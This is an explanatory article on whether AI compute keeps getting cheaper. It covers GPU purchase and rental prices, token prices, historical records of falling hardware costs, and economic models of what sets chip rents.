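# Will compute keep getting cheaper? Chip prices, demand and the cost of renting GPUs

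## What "the price of compute" means

Compute is the processing capacity that companies use to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from graphics processing units, or GPUs, which are chips that do many simple calculations at once. People now also use "GPU" loosely for rival AI chips, such as Google's TPUs. A company that needs compute can buy GPUs and install them in a data centre, or rent them by the hour. The cost of a computation has fallen for decades, and many forecasts about AI assume that it will keep falling.

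Sales figures for new chips support the assumption that compute keeps getting cheaper. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimates that the performance bought by the average dollar spent on AI chips has grown about 49% a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. But rental prices have risen. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reported that an hour on Nvidia's H100, launched in September 2022, cost $3.28 on the compute exchange Ornn on 7 September 2026. A year earlier, the middle half of on-demand prices ran from $2.00 to $3.00, according to the price history in *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* by SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm. Ornn and SemiAnalysis draw on different sellers, so the size of the rise is uncertain.

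Both trends can hold at once, because people use "the price of compute" for at least four different things.

### Four prices

- The purchase price is what a buyer pays to own a chip. For the H100, Epoch AI uses $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025, counting the chip module alone and leaving out the server around it.
- The rental price is what a customer pays per GPU-hour, meaning the use of one GPU of a named model for one hour.
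- The unit price of compute is what a fixed amount of computation costs (say, a billion billion operations), whichever chip performs it.
- The price of a finished AI result is what a user pays for a translated page or a repaired program. AI companies mostly bill by the token, a small piece of text, so this price is the token price multiplied by the number of tokens that the job takes.

Some arithmetic connects them. Suppose a GPU rents for *r* dollars an hour and can perform at most *P* operations per second, and the user's software achieves a fraction *k* of that peak. An hour has 3,600 seconds, so the renter's unit price of compute, per operation, is

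*u* = *r* / (3,600 × *P* × *k*)

The compute for a result that takes *C* operations therefore costs *u* × *C*, and the seller adds a margin. Better software raises *k* and more efficient models lower *C*, so AI output can get cheaper even if the chip market doesn't change.

Suppose a hypothetical chip costs $20,000 at launch and performs one quadrillion operations per second. Two years later, the maker replaces it with a version that costs $30,000 and performs three quadrillion. The purchase price has risen by half, but performance has tripled, so a buyer who keeps each version for the same number of years pays half as much per operation for the new one. Real chips have followed this pattern for a decade. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did at its launch in 2016 and delivers roughly 200 times the performance.

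Suppose a law firm's supplier rents one of the original Qs to summarise contracts. In the first year, the chip rents for $2.00 an hour and summarises 40 contracts an hour, at five cents each. By the third year, GPUs are scarce and the same chip rents for $3.00 an hour. But the supplier has switched to a more efficient model with better software, and now summarises 120 contracts an hour, at two and a half cents each. Although the rental price has risen by 50%, the compute cost of a summary has halved. If the supplier passes the saving on, the price the law firm pays has also halved.

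In the example, the buyer of the new Q pays half as much per operation as before, while the renter of the old Q would pay 50% more if the software ran no better. The unit price of compute therefore depends on whether one calculates it from purchase prices or from rents. Forecasts that rely on cheaper hardware usually start from purchase prices, and most disagreement about the future is over how closely and how soon rents will follow.

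Token prices fell in 2026 while GPU rents rose, as Phillips (2026) pointed out in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, gave figures for both in an earnings call on 17 November. According to a Chinese account of the call, 东方财富网's *直击英伟达财报电话会 Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (2026), she said that token prices had dropped by nearly 60% since May. Rents for the B300, one of Nvidia's newer chips, had risen by more than 60% since its launch, and customers were renewing leases on chips of the H100's generation at up to twice the original price. Kress attributed this to cheaper tokens leading people to use far more of them. OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models, was handling 35 times as many tokens a week as a year before. Kress has an interest in stressing demand because Nvidia sells the chips, but both price movements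 match what Phillips found in data from other firms.

The price of a token only approximates the price of a result. AI agents that work through a task in many steps can use far more tokens than a single answer would, so a user can pay more for a finished job even when each token costs less.

### Nvidia's chip generations

Most spending on AI chips goes to Nvidia, and most rental prices are for one of its chips. Nvidia names each generation after a scientist. A "GB" version combines Blackwell GPUs with Nvidia's Grace processor, and Vera Rubin combines Rubin GPUs with a processor named Vera.

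| Generation | Chips | Launched | Peak performance per dollar (H100 in 2025 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ampere | A100 | 2020 | 0.65 |
| Hopper | H100, H200 | 2022, 2023 | 1.00 |
| Blackwell | B200, GB200 | 2024 | 1.76 |
| Blackwell Ultra | B300, GB300 | 2025 | 2.33 |
| Rubin | Vera Rubin | 2026 | no estimate yet |

The last column, from Epoch AI, shows price-performance, measured as peak operations per second per dollar of purchase price. Raw speed has grown faster than price-performance because the newer chips also cost more. Epoch AI weights each operation by the number of bits it works on, so an operation on 16-bit numbers counts twice as much as one on 8-bit numbers. The A100 figure dates from late 2023 and the others from late 2025. The two Blackwell rows use the GB versions.

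Rubin is too new to be in the series. NVIDIA announced in November 2026 that the Vera Rubin NVL72, a system that links 72 GPUs, had shipped. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reported record first sales for the platform. Vera Rubin Ultra is due in 2027 and the next generation, Feynman, in 2028, according to *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026).

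Newer chips cost more per hour because they do more work in that time. When the H100 rented for $3.28 an hour on Ornn, the H200 was $4.56 and the B200 was $6.75. Peak speed explains only part of these gaps. The H200 does arithmetic no faster than the H100 and differs mainly in having more and faster memory, yet renters paid 39% more for it. Which chip is the best value also depends on the job. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, an account of the rental market in early 2026, notes that the largest models run best on big linked systems such as the GB300 NVL72, while the H100 can still be the most economical choice for training. Any single price for compute hides these differences.

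### Who rents to whom

Nvidia sells mainly to two types of cloud company. Hyperscalers, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are the largest and use much of their capacity themselves. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda, are newer and mainly rent out GPUs. Their biggest customers are AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, followed by smaller AI developers and ordinary businesses.

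The chain is often longer than that. In some large deals, a neocloud builds the data centre, and a hyperscaler leases it and passes the compute on to an AI company. According to SemiAnalysis, the hyperscaler is involved because banks lend to the neocloud on better terms when its customer has a top credit rating, and the hyperscaler takes a cut in return. Renters also sublet. In early 2026, when GPUs were very hard to find, some split up their clusters and rented out the parts. By December, at least some had a different motive. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* reports that brokers were describing AI start-ups that had apparently committed to more servers than they needed and were quietly looking for others to rent them.

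### On-demand, spot and contract prices

A customer who rents on demand pays a posted price and can stop at any time. Spot capacity is whatever the provider has spare, and the provider may take it back at short notice. Under a contract, the customer commits to a fixed term at a negotiated price, typically paying about a quarter in advance. Contracts make up most of the market by value. SemiAnalysis divides them into terms of three months to about three years, which smaller AI companies use for much of their renting, and terms of four or five years, which the large AI companies use to rent whole clusters.

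These prices respond differently to demand. Providers of on-demand capacity rarely change their prices, so when demand grows, the number of idle GPUs falls first. From November 2025 to January 2026, the middle half of on-demand prices for an H100 stayed at $2.20 to $3.00 an hour in SemiAnalysis' records, and in February there were none left to rent. Prices for one-year contracts rose from $1.45 to $1.95 in October to $2.00 to $2.70 by March. Posted on-demand prices therefore hid most of the shortage. Spot prices can exaggerate a shortage. That spring, customers were competing to pay $14 an hour for a B200 on Amazon's cloud.

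Rental prices vary widely even for a single GPU model on similar terms. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026) lists H100 rates from $1.49 an hour on the marketplace Vast.ai to $6.98 on Microsoft's Azure, with Amazon's prepaid blocks of capacity at $5.97. Advertised prices also differ from the prices customers pay. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives a median advertised rate of $3.53 for mid-October 2026, compared with $2.74 for an index of actual neocloud transactions. Price trends can also depend on the size of the deal. EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026) reports Elon Musk saying in late November that deployments of roughly 5,000 GPUs or fewer were getting cheaper while some tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive.

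A claim that H100 rents rose or fell means little unless it specifies the kind of rental. The October 2026 price of $2.74 is about 60% above the one-year contract price in October 2025, which was about $1.70. But it is slightly below SemiAnalysis' composite index for October 2025, which mixes several kinds of rental and stood at $2.84. Neither comparison proves that rents rose or fell, because that requires a series that tracks only one kind of rental.

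### From GPU-hours to years and gigawatts

A year has 8,760 hours, so the yearly rent of one GPU is its hourly price times 8,760. At $1.70 an hour an H100 brings in $14,892 a year, and at $3.28 it brings in $28,733, which is more than the $26,000 that Epoch AI gives as its purchase price in 2025. But the owner also has to pay for the server, the network, the building, electricity and staff out of that rent, and a GPU that goes unrented for a fifth of the year earns a fifth less.

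Large deals usually state capacity in megawatts or gigawatts of electrical power rather than in GPUs, because the power supply and cooling fix the size of a data centre, while the chips inside can change. One campus planned in Ohio is to provide OpenAI with about 4.25 gigawatts under 20-year leases, and any GPUs installed at the start will probably be scrapped before the leases end. Power can also be harder to get than chips. When an analyst asked how Nvidia allocates scarce chips, Kress spoke of land, electricity and buildings, and of whether a customer could switch the machines on in the quarter they arrived, 东方财富网 reported.

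Converting between the two units requires knowing how much power each GPU uses, including its share of the power for surrounding equipment. SemiAnalysis equates 50 megawatts with about 24,000 GB300 GPUs, or roughly 2.1 kilowatts each. At that rate, a gigawatt powers about 480,000 GPUs, and each extra dollar of hourly rent per GPU adds $4.2 billion to the gigawatt's yearly rent.

The conversion helps check large claims. When estimating the cost of a delay, Kress assumed that a one-gigawatt AI data centre takes in nearly $50 billion a year. Spread over 480,000 GPUs, that is about $104,000 per GPU per year, or $11.90 an hour, far above the $6.75 an hour that a B200 rented for on Ornn in September. The two figures can both be right, because an operator can earn more per GPU-hour by selling finished AI output than by renting out the chip. The number of GPUs in a gigawatt, and therefore the amount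 of compute, also varies by chip generation.

### Two predictions about rents

Until late 2025, most people in the industry expected rents for the H100 and H200 to drop steeply once Blackwell chips arrived in quantity, because the newer chips compute much more cheaply. This expectation followed from a general prediction that rents fall with the cost of hardware, since nobody will keep paying more for an hour on an old chip than the same work would cost on a new one.

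The rival prediction is that rents follow the value of the work the chips do. SemiAnalysis argued in early 2026 that if AI tools return five to ten times what they cost, rents can rise a long way before customers cut back.

The two predictions apply to different conditions and time spans. The first assumes that customers who find rents too high can get new chips and the power to run them, which may take years when factories and grid connections are at capacity. The second applies until then, while the number of working GPUs is roughly fixed and customers bid against one another for them. Higher rents in 2026 are therefore compatible with much lower rents later. The shortage may already be easing in places. In late November 2026, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described excess supply that had built up within weeks.

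## Hardware records: how fast computation has become cheaper to buy

The prediction that rents will follow the cost of hardware draws on a long record of chips and computers getting cheaper. The amount of computation a dollar of hardware can do has grown enormously, but the pace has varied widely between periods and types of chip, and economists still disagree about how to measure it.

### From transistor counts to costs

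Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors, the tiny switches a chip uses to compute, doubles about every two years at little extra cost per chip. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed in 1965 that the number was doubling every year and expected this to continue for ten years. In 1975 he changed the forecast to a doubling every two years, or 41% growth a year. The industry kept close to that pace for decades. According to *Accounting for Growth in the Information Age*, the first logic chip had 2,300 transistors in 1971 and the Pentium 4 had 42 million in November 2000, which works out to growth of about 40% a year.

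Transistor counts alone don't determine prices. A chip with twice as many transistors is no bargain if it costs twice as much to make. To get from counts to costs, Flamm (2020), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, uses an identity:

cost per transistor = (cost of processing 1 mm² of silicon) × (mm² of silicon per transistor)

Each new generation of manufacturing equipment shrinks the smallest feature a factory can print by about 30%. A transistor shrinks in both length and width, so it takes up about half the area (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). For decades, the cost of processing a given area of silicon rose only slowly, because factories periodically moved to larger wafers, the discs on which they print many chips at once. The cost of a transistor therefore roughly halved with each generation. New generations came every three years until the mid-1990s, which implies that the cost fell by 21% a year, and then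 every two years, which implies a fall of almost 30% a year.

After 2002, rising processing costs began to offset some of the savings from smaller transistors. According to figures Flamm read off an Intel presentation, a transistor in 2014 took up about 4% of the area it had needed in 2002, but each square millimetre cost 2.5 times as much to process. Intel's cost per transistor still fell by 89%, or 17% a year. In the figures, the area shrinks by the same proportion in five successive generations, and Flamm suspects that Intel reported a trend instead of measurements.

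Companies that pay other firms to make their chips fared worse. Several, including Nvidia, complained that around 2012 their manufacturing costs stopped falling as they used to. Nvidia and its rival AMD skipped the next manufacturing generation for their graphics chips and stayed on the older one for five years. Design was getting more expensive too. One estimate Flamm cites puts the cost of designing an advanced chip at under $30 million in 2004 and $270 million in 2014.

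### Speed, energy and factories

Until about 2004, smaller transistors also made chips faster. Robert Dennard of IBM worked out in 1974 how a transistor's speed and power use change as it shrinks. Under his rule, known as Dennard scaling, a 30% cut in length lets the transistor switch about 40% more often and halves the power it uses. Because the transistor's area also halves, the chip gets no hotter.

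This stopped working in the mid-2000s, when faster switching began to produce more heat than affordable cooling could remove. In Flamm's analysis of Intel desktop processors, performance on one standard set of tests grew 58% a year from 1995 to 2000, but only 17% a year from 2005 to 2016. Chipmakers responded by putting several processors on each chip, which helps only when software can divide up the work. AI models mostly need huge numbers of multiplications that a chip can do at the same time, so this limit slowed GPUs less than ordinary processors.

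Improvement in energy efficiency has slowed as well. In 2010, the researcher Jonathan Koomey reported that the number of computations per joule had doubled every 1.57 years for about half a century, a trend known as Koomey's law. He later found that after 2000 each doubling took about 2.6 years. Over a decade, the older rate multiplies efficiency by about 80 and the newer one by about 14. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) puts the doubling time for AI chips at two years, a little faster than the newer rate. Where power is scarce, efficiency matters as much as chip price because it determines how much computing a gigawatt can support.

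According to Rock's law, the cost of building a chip factory doubles every four years. By 2015 it had reached about $14 billion. Some observers think the cost has risen more slowly, with a plateau in the late 1990s. A more expensive factory can still make cheaper transistors if its output grows faster than its cost.

### Nordhaus's two centuries of computing costs

The longest price record comes from William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) covers 253 devices, from mechanical calculators to the personal computers of 2006. Nordhaus expressed their speed as a multiple of what a person can do by hand, which he set at seven seconds to add two five-digit numbers and 80 seconds to multiply them. He measured the oldest machines by the time they took to add, and later ones by formulas that combine arithmetic speed with memory, and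 then by standard test programs. He linked these measures into one series.

Nordhaus turned each purchase price into an hourly cost. For each year, he charged 10% of the price for interest and 10% for depreciation, spread this over 2,000 hours of use, and added running costs. A $1,000 computer would cost $200 a year to own, or ten cents an hour. Dividing the hourly cost by the machine's speed gives the cost of a computation.

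Adjusted for inflation, the cost of computation fell by a factor of about seven trillion between 1850 and 2006. Almost all of the fall came after the trend changed around 1944. The cost fell about 31% a year from 1945 to 1980, and about 47% a year after 1980. (Nordhaus gives these as logarithmic rates of 37% and 64%, which are easy to misread as ordinary percentages.) The rapid fall began with relays and vacuum tubes, some twenty years before Moore's prediction, and continued through the change to transistors and then microprocessors.

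The main weakness of the series is that the tasks kept changing. Calculators in 1900 added columns of figures, while the test programs of 2000 included chess and simulations of quantum physics. The tests also aren't weighted by how much each task matters to users. When Nordhaus compared two tests on the same 30 computers from 1998 and 1999, performance per dollar improved by 27% a year on one and 46% on the other. Errors of that size hardly affect a fall by a factor of trillions, but they make it hard to tell whether progress has sped up or slowed down over a few years. The long-run total does look sound. When a colleague checked it by timing simple additions and multiplications on a modern Dell computer, the machine was 470 billion times as fast as a person, compared with 410 billion in the linked series.

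*Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) extended the record to 2022 and found a marked slowdown. For ordinary processors, the cost of computation fell about 36% a year from 2000 to 2005, 19% a year over the next decade, and only 3% a year from 2015 to 2022. The last figure averages four tests with widely differing results. On one the cost fell 11% a year, and on another it rose 15%. The cost of computation on GPUs fell faster, by 28% a year from 2006 to 2015 and 17% a year after that. Coyle and Hampton measured GPUs on 32-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI notes that shorter number formats and circuits designed for AI brought gains beyond the trend in standard arithmetic.

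### How an index can miss a fall in prices

In Nordhaus's series, the cost of computation fell about 44% a year from 1990 to 2002, much faster than the US government's price index for personal computers and workstations, which fell about 27% a year from 1993 to 2004. Part of the gap arises because the other parts of a computer were not getting cheaper as quickly as the processor. In late 2005, for example, Dell sold an $809 machine with a $218 processor. But even indices for processors alone can be inaccurate, because processors keep changing.

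Suppose a company sells chip A for $300, and it scores 100 on a performance test. A year later the company launches chip B, which also costs $300 but scores 150, and keeps A at $300. A statistician who compares the price of the same model in both years finds no change, but one who adjusts for quality finds that the price per point of performance has fallen by a third, from $3 to $2. If the company had cut A to $200 to compete with B, both would have found a fall of a third.

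A "matched-model" index compares prices of the same model over time, so it works only if sellers reprice their old products. *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2017) found that Intel had largely stopped doing so. Within a year of launch, Intel cut the list price of every desktop processor it released in 2000 or 2001, but of only about a fifth of those it released from 2010 to 2012. The US producer price index, which used matched models, showed processor prices falling 48% a year from 2000 to 2004 but only 6% a year from 2009 to 2013.

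Byrne and colleagues instead used a "hedonic" index, which estimates by regression how much buyers pay for quality. They matched Intel's list prices to test scores for 177 desktop processors and, for each pair of neighbouring years, fitted the equation

ln(price) = *a* + *b* × ln(performance) + *d* × *D*

where *D* is 1 for prices from the later year and 0 otherwise. The coefficient *d* then gives the change in price between the two years for chips of equal performance. For 2012 to 2013 it was −0.251, a fall of about 22%. They used only prices from each chip's first year on sale, since a list price that never changes may have little to do with what customers pay later. On this measure prices fell 42% a year from 2000 to 2004, 46% from 2004 to 2009, and 42% from 2009 to 2013. If that is right, the official index missed most of the later fall.

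The main weakness is that Intel doesn't publish what its customers pay, so even first-year prices may be off. The result also depends heavily on how quality is measured. When Byrne and colleagues replaced the test scores with technical features such as clock speed and number of cores, the estimated price decline for 2009 to 2013 shrank from 42% a year to 14%. They reject the lower figure because it implies that chips barely improved after 2004. Flamm thinks the higher figure is wrong, because technical features affect what a chip costs to make as well as how fast it runs, so a regression that leaves them out can give a misleading price trend. He also points to memory chips, whose quality is less open to dispute. South Korea's export prices for the most common type fell 38% a year from 2005 to 2011 and then rose about 2% a year until 2016.

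Someone who only wants the cheapest operations may not need to settle this dispute. In the 2009 to 2012 regressions *b* was about 2.6, so a chip with 10% more performance sold for about 28% more, and the index of Byrne and colleagues therefore gives extra speed more than proportional weight. A simpler calculation uses their other figures. List prices of new chips fell 11% a year from 2000 to 2013, and performance on tests that keep all of a chip's processors busy rose 29% a year from 2004 to 2013. Together these imply that the cost of a unit of performance fell by roughly 30% a year.

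Even a perfect price index would reflect more than technology, because prices include profit. Aizcorbe (2002) found in *Why Are Semiconductor Prices Falling So Fast?* that Intel's markups on processors shrank substantially in the 1990s, so part of that decade's steep fall in prices may have come from lower margins. AI chip prices could fall for the same reason, since Nvidia's margins are high.

### Epoch AI's record for AI chips

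Most older series give every chip model equal weight, however few people bought it. Epoch AI's 2026 study weights chips by what buyers spent on them. It covers 24 chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon, and runs from the first quarter of 2023 to the last quarter of 2025. For each quarter, the formula is

performance per dollar = Σ (performance of chip *i* × units sold) / Σ (price of chip *i* × units sold)

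Performance is again bit-weighted peak speed, and prices are in constant 2025 dollars. Performance per dollar rose from about 560 billion bit-operations per second to about 1.4 trillion. A trend line through the twelve quarters gives a growth rate of 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. At that rate, buyers paid about 33% less each year for the same peak performance.

Performance per dollar grew about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The averages and shares in this table are calculated from Epoch AI's figures for each chip.

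| Quarter | Average performance per dollar (H100 in 2025 = 1) | Share of spending on Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | 0.92 | 0% |
| Q2 2024 | 0.98 | 0% |
| Q4 2024 | 1.29 | 20% |
| Q2 2025 | 1.96 | 60% |
| Q4 2025 | 2.32 | 79% |

During the flat period, buyers spent most of their money on the H100 and H200. The H100 got a little cheaper and, after inflation, its performance per dollar rose by about 8% a year over the three years. Nearly all the rest of the growth came from buyers replacing one generation with the next. By late 2025 this effect was fading, and the average rose only from 2.27 to 2.32 in the last quarter. Epoch AI (2026) still gave 49% in its November overview of trends, when Rubin was already on sale.

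The 49% figure therefore depends a good deal on the dates used. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives about 40% a year, and stopping in mid-2024 gives 6%. The confidence interval comes from resampling the same data, so it doesn't account for the possibility that a future generation improves much more or much less than Blackwell did. Differences in the rate also compound. After ten years, a dollar buys about 22 times as much performance at 36% a year and about 160 times as much at 66%.

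Peak performance is also an imperfect measure of useful work, and memory, networking and software may have recently improved more than arithmetic performance. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

The prices are approximate too. Except for the H100 and H200, Epoch AI uses one price per chip for the whole period, so the study misses later discounts and increases. It also ends before memory and server prices rose in 2026.

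Google and Amazon mostly didn't sell their chips, so Epoch AI uses what the companies paid their manufacturing partners. This makes the chips look cheaper than they would be for an outside buyer. Google's TPU v6e scores 5.88 on the table's scale, compared with 2.33 for Nvidia's GB300, and part of that gap is Nvidia's profit. This raises the average only modestly because most spending is on Nvidia chips. Without the TPU v6e and Amazon's Trainium2, the last quarter's average would be about 2.18 instead of 2.32, though it would still include some other Google chips.

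### Earlier estimates and how they compare

Epoch AI's earlier estimates were lower. Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025) cites a 2022 study by Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu for its statement that GPU speed per dollar doubles roughly every 2.5 years, or grows about 32% a year. *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) reports a similar rate for leading data-centre chips. For that estimate, Epoch AI calculated the price per chip by dividing the launch price of a complete eight-GPU Nvidia server by eight, so the price includes a share of the cost of the server and the links between chips.

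The rise in the estimate from about 30% to 49% is weak evidence that progress has sped up, because the newer study covers a different period, leaves out servers, includes chips priced near production cost, and gives the most weight to the best sellers. The next table converts the main estimates to the yearly fall in the cost of a given amount of computation. For example, 30% growth in performance per dollar is a 23% fall in cost.

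| Source | Hardware | Period | Yearly fall in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus | Computers | 1945–1980 | 31% |
| Nordhaus | Computers | 1980–2006 | 47% |
| Byrne and colleagues | Intel desktop processors | 2000–2013 | 44% |
| Coyle and Hampton | Ordinary processors | 2015–2022 | 3% |
| Coyle and Hampton | GPUs | 2015–2022 | 17% |
| Rahman | Leading data-centre chips | Up to 2024 | 23% |
| Epoch AI | AI chips, by spending | 2023–2025 | 33% |

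The methods differ too much for precise comparisons. Still, AI chips have been getting cheaper much faster than ordinary processors recently did, though probably not as fast as computers did in the 1980s and 1990s.

### What purchase prices leave out

None of these hardware series contains a market rent. Nordhaus's hourly cost comes closest, but he calculates it from the purchase price, so it can't rise when customers bid up rents. His rates of 10% for interest and 10% for depreciation come to about 59 cents an hour for a $26,000 H100 that runs all year. The actual rent in September 2026 was $3.28 an hour. Some of the difference pays for the server, building and electricity, and some covers faster depreciation than Nordhaus assumed. The rest is profit, which may include a premium for scarcity. The size of each part can't be calculated from the purchase price alone.

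Purchase records also cover only chips being bought now, while many rented chips were bought years ago. The H100 and H200 made up only 1% of spending in the last quarter of Epoch AI's data, but many were still in use in data centres. A quoted H100 rent tracks a single model, as a matched-model index does, so a fair comparison with purchase prices would need the rent per unit of performance.

Purchase prices also don't show how long a buyer has to wait to use the chips. Epoch AI counts chips when they are sold, but some sit idle until a data centre has the power to run them.

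Some older evidence suggests that rents depend on more than hardware. Coyle and Hampton tracked the UK prices of two common types of Amazon cloud server from 2010 to 2022, adjusting for hardware improvements. The prices fell fastest around late 2013, when new competitors entered the UK market, and more slowly from the mid-2010s.

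## Theory: what sets the rent of a chip

Economists can predict the rent of a chip from the cost of the hardware or from the value of the work it does. In the first case they calculate the rent that makes a chip worth buying, and in the second they calculate what customers will pay for the chips that exist. The two results can differ until supply catches up with demand.

### The rent an owner needs

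Suppose an investor can either leave her money in the bank or buy a chip, rent it out for a year and then sell it. If the chip pays better than the bank, other investors will also buy chips, and the extra supply will push rents down. If it pays worse, they will stop buying. Rents settle where both choices pay the same. *The Hall-Jorgenson Model of Investment* derives a formula from this condition, following 1967 work by the economists Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson.

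Let *P* be the purchase price, *i* the interest rate, *w* the share of the chip's value lost to wear each year, and *R* the yearly rent after running costs. The bank would pay *iP*. The chip pays *R*, minus *wP* for wear, minus whatever the owner loses because new chips have become cheaper. If the replacement cost (the cost of getting the same computation from the newest chip on sale) falls by a fraction *f* each year, that loss is *fP*. The two choices pay the same when

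*iP* = *R* − *wP* − *fP*

Solving for *R* and adding running costs gives what economists call the user cost of capital:

yearly rent = purchase price × (interest + wear + expected yearly fall in replacement cost) + running costs

Suppose a chip costs $30,000, interest is 10% a year, wear is 5% a year, and the owner expects the chip's replacement cost to fall 33% a year, the rate implied by Epoch AI's figures for recent AI chips. Before running costs, she needs $30,000 × 0.48 = $14,400 a year in rent, or $1.64 an hour. Interest accounts for $3,000 of that, wear for $1,500 and the expected fall in replacement cost for $9,900. If she expected no fall, she would need only $4,500 a year, or $0.51 an hour.

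The prospect of cheaper chips makes today's chips more expensive to rent. Next year a competitor will be able to buy the same computation for $20,100 and undercut anyone who still charges this year's rent, so the owner has to recover the $9,900 this year. In *Cost of Capital Services and the National Accounts*, Schreyer, Diewert and Harrison (2005) likewise advised statisticians that when owners expect an asset to lose value quickly, the rent has to include that loss.

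The required rent then falls along with the replacement cost:

| Year | Hourly rent if replacement cost falls 33% a year | Hourly rent if it doesn't fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.64 | $0.51 |
| 2 | $1.10 | $0.51 |
| 3 | $0.74 | $0.51 |
| 4 | $0.49 | $0.51 |
| 5 | $0.33 | $0.51 |

So fast progress in hardware makes compute more expensive at first and cheaper later. If investors learned that progress was about to stop, the rent they need would drop immediately, but from the fourth year on it would be higher than if progress had continued.

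Running costs and idle time add a good deal to the rent a GPU's owner needs to cover costs. *Who Pays for Thinking?* (2026), a study of how AI companies bill their customers, estimates the cost of a GPU in a $285,000 server that holds eight. Networking and storage add 18% to the server's price, and the owner pays off the total over five years at 9.33% interest. With about $0.46 an hour for upkeep and hosting, each GPU costs about $1.70 an hour before electricity. Electricity, at the study's price of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, adds up to about $0.20, which brings running costs to around $0.65 an hour. An idle GPU earns nothing, so the rent from busy hours also has to cover the idle ones. To cover the $1.70, each busy hour has to bring in about $2.40 if the GPU is busy 70% of the time, $1.90 at 90% and $3.40 at 50%.

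The study spreads the cost of the server evenly over five years, so the owner has to earn as much in the fifth year as in the first. That makes sense if a customer has signed a five-year contract. For the $30,000 chip, an even payment over five years at 10% interest would be $0.90 an hour, assuming the chip is worthless at the end. An owner who rents by the month can't count on getting $0.90 in year five, so she needs to charge more at the start. Part of the discount on a long contract therefore compensates the customer for taking on the risk that chips get cheaper.

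The formula also works in reverse. Diewert shows in *Issues in the Measurement of Capital Services* that, under certain assumptions, the rents and depreciation of machines of different ages can be calculated from their purchase prices, and vice versa. If customers bid the rent up from $1.64 to $3.28, and investors expect rents to decline from there at the same yearly rate, the $30,000 chip becomes worth $60,000 and Nvidia could raise its price. The purchase price is therefore a stable basis for rents only if competition keeps it close to the cost of making the chip.

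### How new chips affect old rents

In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a 2026 interview, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel describes one way to value an H100, based on what the same computing would cost on newer chips. He puts the cost of owning an H100 at $1.40 an hour, spread over five years, and says it might have rented for $2.00 an hour in 2024. About every two years, Nvidia triples or quadruples performance and raises the price by 50% to 100%. If performance triples and the price rises by half, each operation costs half as much, so by this method the H100's rent should fall to $1.00 once Blackwell chips are plentiful in 2026. If the Rubin generation then triples performance again at twice the price, the rent should fall by another third, to about $0.70 in 2027.

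This sequence depends on a plentiful supply of new chips. A customer can refuse to pay $2.00 an hour for an H100 only if someone will rent her the equivalent share of a Blackwell for $1.00. Dylan Patel thinks rents would fall this way if Nvidia could make unlimited numbers of its newest chip. Because it can't, he argues, the rent depends on how much value customers can get from an H100 today. That value has grown because AI models have improved. GPT-5.4 is better than GPT-4 and cheaper to run, so the same chip can produce more tokens, and each is worth more. He concluded that an H100 was worth more in 2026 than three years earlier, and said some AI companies had signed contracts to rent H100s at up to $2.40 an hour.

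Old and new chips still compete during a shortage, but this competition sets only the ratio between their rents. If a B200 does twice the work of an H100, customers will pay about twice as much for it, whether the H100 rents for $1.00 or $3.00. On Ornn in September 2026, the B200 did rent for about twice as much as the H100. New chips lower rents overall by adding to the total supply of compute, which takes much longer than launching a product.

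Cloud computing is an older example of rents following costs. Byrne, Corrado and Sichel found in *The Rise of Cloud Computing* that prices for basic cloud services fell at double-digit yearly rates from 2014 to 2016, while the business grew fast. A boom in demand therefore doesn't have to raise rents. At the time, cloud companies could presumably add ordinary servers about as fast as customers wanted them, which is harder with AI chips.

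### Demand when supply is slow

A simple formula for demand is

*Q* = *A* × *P*^(−*e*)

*Q* is the number of GPU-hours customers want and *P* is the rent. The elasticity, *e*, is the percentage by which *Q* falls when *P* rises by one percent. *A* is the number of GPU-hours customers would rent at one dollar an hour, so it grows when AI models become more useful or more people adopt them.

In the short run, *Q* can't exceed what the existing GPUs provide. The rent has to move until customers want that amount, which means *P* = (*A*/*Q*)^(1/*e*). If both *A* and *Q* grow, the rent multiplies by

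(growth of *A* ÷ growth of *Q*)^(1/*e*)

Suppose *A* grows tenfold while *Q* grows threefold. The ratio is 3.33, and the result depends heavily on the elasticity:

| Elasticity (*e*) | Rent multiplies by | Total spending on compute multiplies by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11.1 | 33 |
| 1 | 3.3 | 10 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 5.5 |

Rents rise whenever *A* grows faster than *Q*, whatever the elasticity. The lower the elasticity, the more rents rise or fall. If supply grew tenfold and *A* only threefold, rents would fall 91% at an elasticity of 0.5.

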